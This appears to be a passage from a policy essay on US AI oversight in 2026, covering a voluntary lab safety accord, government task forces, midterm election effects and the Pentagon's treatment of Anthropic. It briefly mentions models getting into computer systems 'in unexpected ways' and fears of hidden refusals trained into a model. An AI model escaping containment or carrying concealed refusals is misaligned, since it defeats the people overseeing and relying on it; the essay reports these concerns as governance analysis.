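On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed an agreement on AI safety. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, while Trump called it morally binding. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists the four commitments:

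1. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its AI can do.
2. It creates teams of its own to run them.
3. It works with independent outside auditors.
4. It forms an independent committee to oversee the teams.

The companies and the White House set deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the year. They also agreed to announce how they would keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", as happened at Hugging Face. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance.

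These steps might prevent some accidents. An auditor who finds that a test environment leaks does some good even if the company pays for the audit. But the companies hire the auditors, and the committees belong to the companies' own boards. OpenAI has already accepted more than this, because its foundation's safety committee can halt a release. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in the fall that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

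| Proposal or agreement | Who would own the lab? | Who would have the weights? | Who could stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Its present owners | The lab, and the government on request | The lab; the government only if the lab failed to cooperate |
| Sanders's levy | The public would own about half | The lab | The lab's managers, or the public's directors if they could block a vote |
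| Non-voting 5 percent stake | The public would own 5 percent | The lab | The lab |
| Ackerman's seizure | The state | The state | The state |
| White House accord | Its present owners | The lab | The lab |

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force that he calls the Super Intelligence Force because he dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its report is due within 120 days, or around 1 February 2027.

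The task force is supposed to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. Ferguson's agency is investigating several labs, so he has to police companies whose success he is helping to promote. Kalash warned that a government that owned shares would face the same conflict, but Ferguson's conflict does not come from share ownership.

The Justice Department added a task force of its own on 5 November. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its targets are foreign states, criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud. Most of these are outsiders who might misuse or steal the technology, and a lab that kept a dangerous model under its own control would not obviously be a target.

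### What the midterms could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) doubts that AI decided many votes but thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely. Writing the day after the election, he expected the party to have perhaps 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so on his estimate Democrats would need four Republicans to pass one.

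They would need far more votes to override the president, who keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. An override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, according to Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026). On Hashim's numbers, they would need the votes of 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

Congress can investigate without the president's signature, and from January 2027 Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena the labs and the officials who deal with them. According to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026), House Democrats have already asked five labs to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards and independent audits before a model's release. Such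 audits would go well beyond the accord if someone other than the company could act on the results.

Some Democrats also favor giving AI companies federal charters, as banks have. If Congress had to renew the charters, it would have a regular chance to bargain with the companies, as Parliament had with the East India Company. The party's committee leaders have talked about ending tax breaks for data centers, a much smaller step than taking half the stock. Sanders will have to reintroduce his bill in the new Congress.

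### Did officials apply the claim consistently?

Hegseth cited democratic control when the administration excluded Anthropic in February 2026, but the Pentagon then signed with competitors whose executives were also unelected. Seven months later, the administration left all of these companies, including Anthropic, to regulate themselves.

Hegseth's defenders could say these decisions fit a narrower principle, that no supplier may tell the military what to do. A government can hold this principle without caring who owns the models or how companies test them. On that reading, excluding Anthropic was a purchasing decision and the accord was about product safety. The administration followed this principle fairly consistently.

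But the narrower principle is much weaker than the legitimacy argument. A lab could accept every term the Pentagon wanted and still keep a more capable model for its own use. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and still graded GPT-6 Astra and set the access rules by itself. Officials who thought companies should not hold decisive military power would have wanted some say in those decisions, or at least in the next ones.

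The treatment of Anthropic is also odd under the narrower principle. The Pentagon said it could not trust Anthropic because the company might train hidden refusals into a model. Yet under the accord, the White House is relying on Anthropic's team, and on an auditor Anthropic hires, to notice when the company's models misbehave. Michael, who wrote the memo describing Anthropic as a growing risk, is on the task force implementing the accord. Different parts of a government often disagree, and a company can be a bad military supplier but honest about safety. Still, if Michael's memo was right, Anthropic needed an inspector it did not choose.
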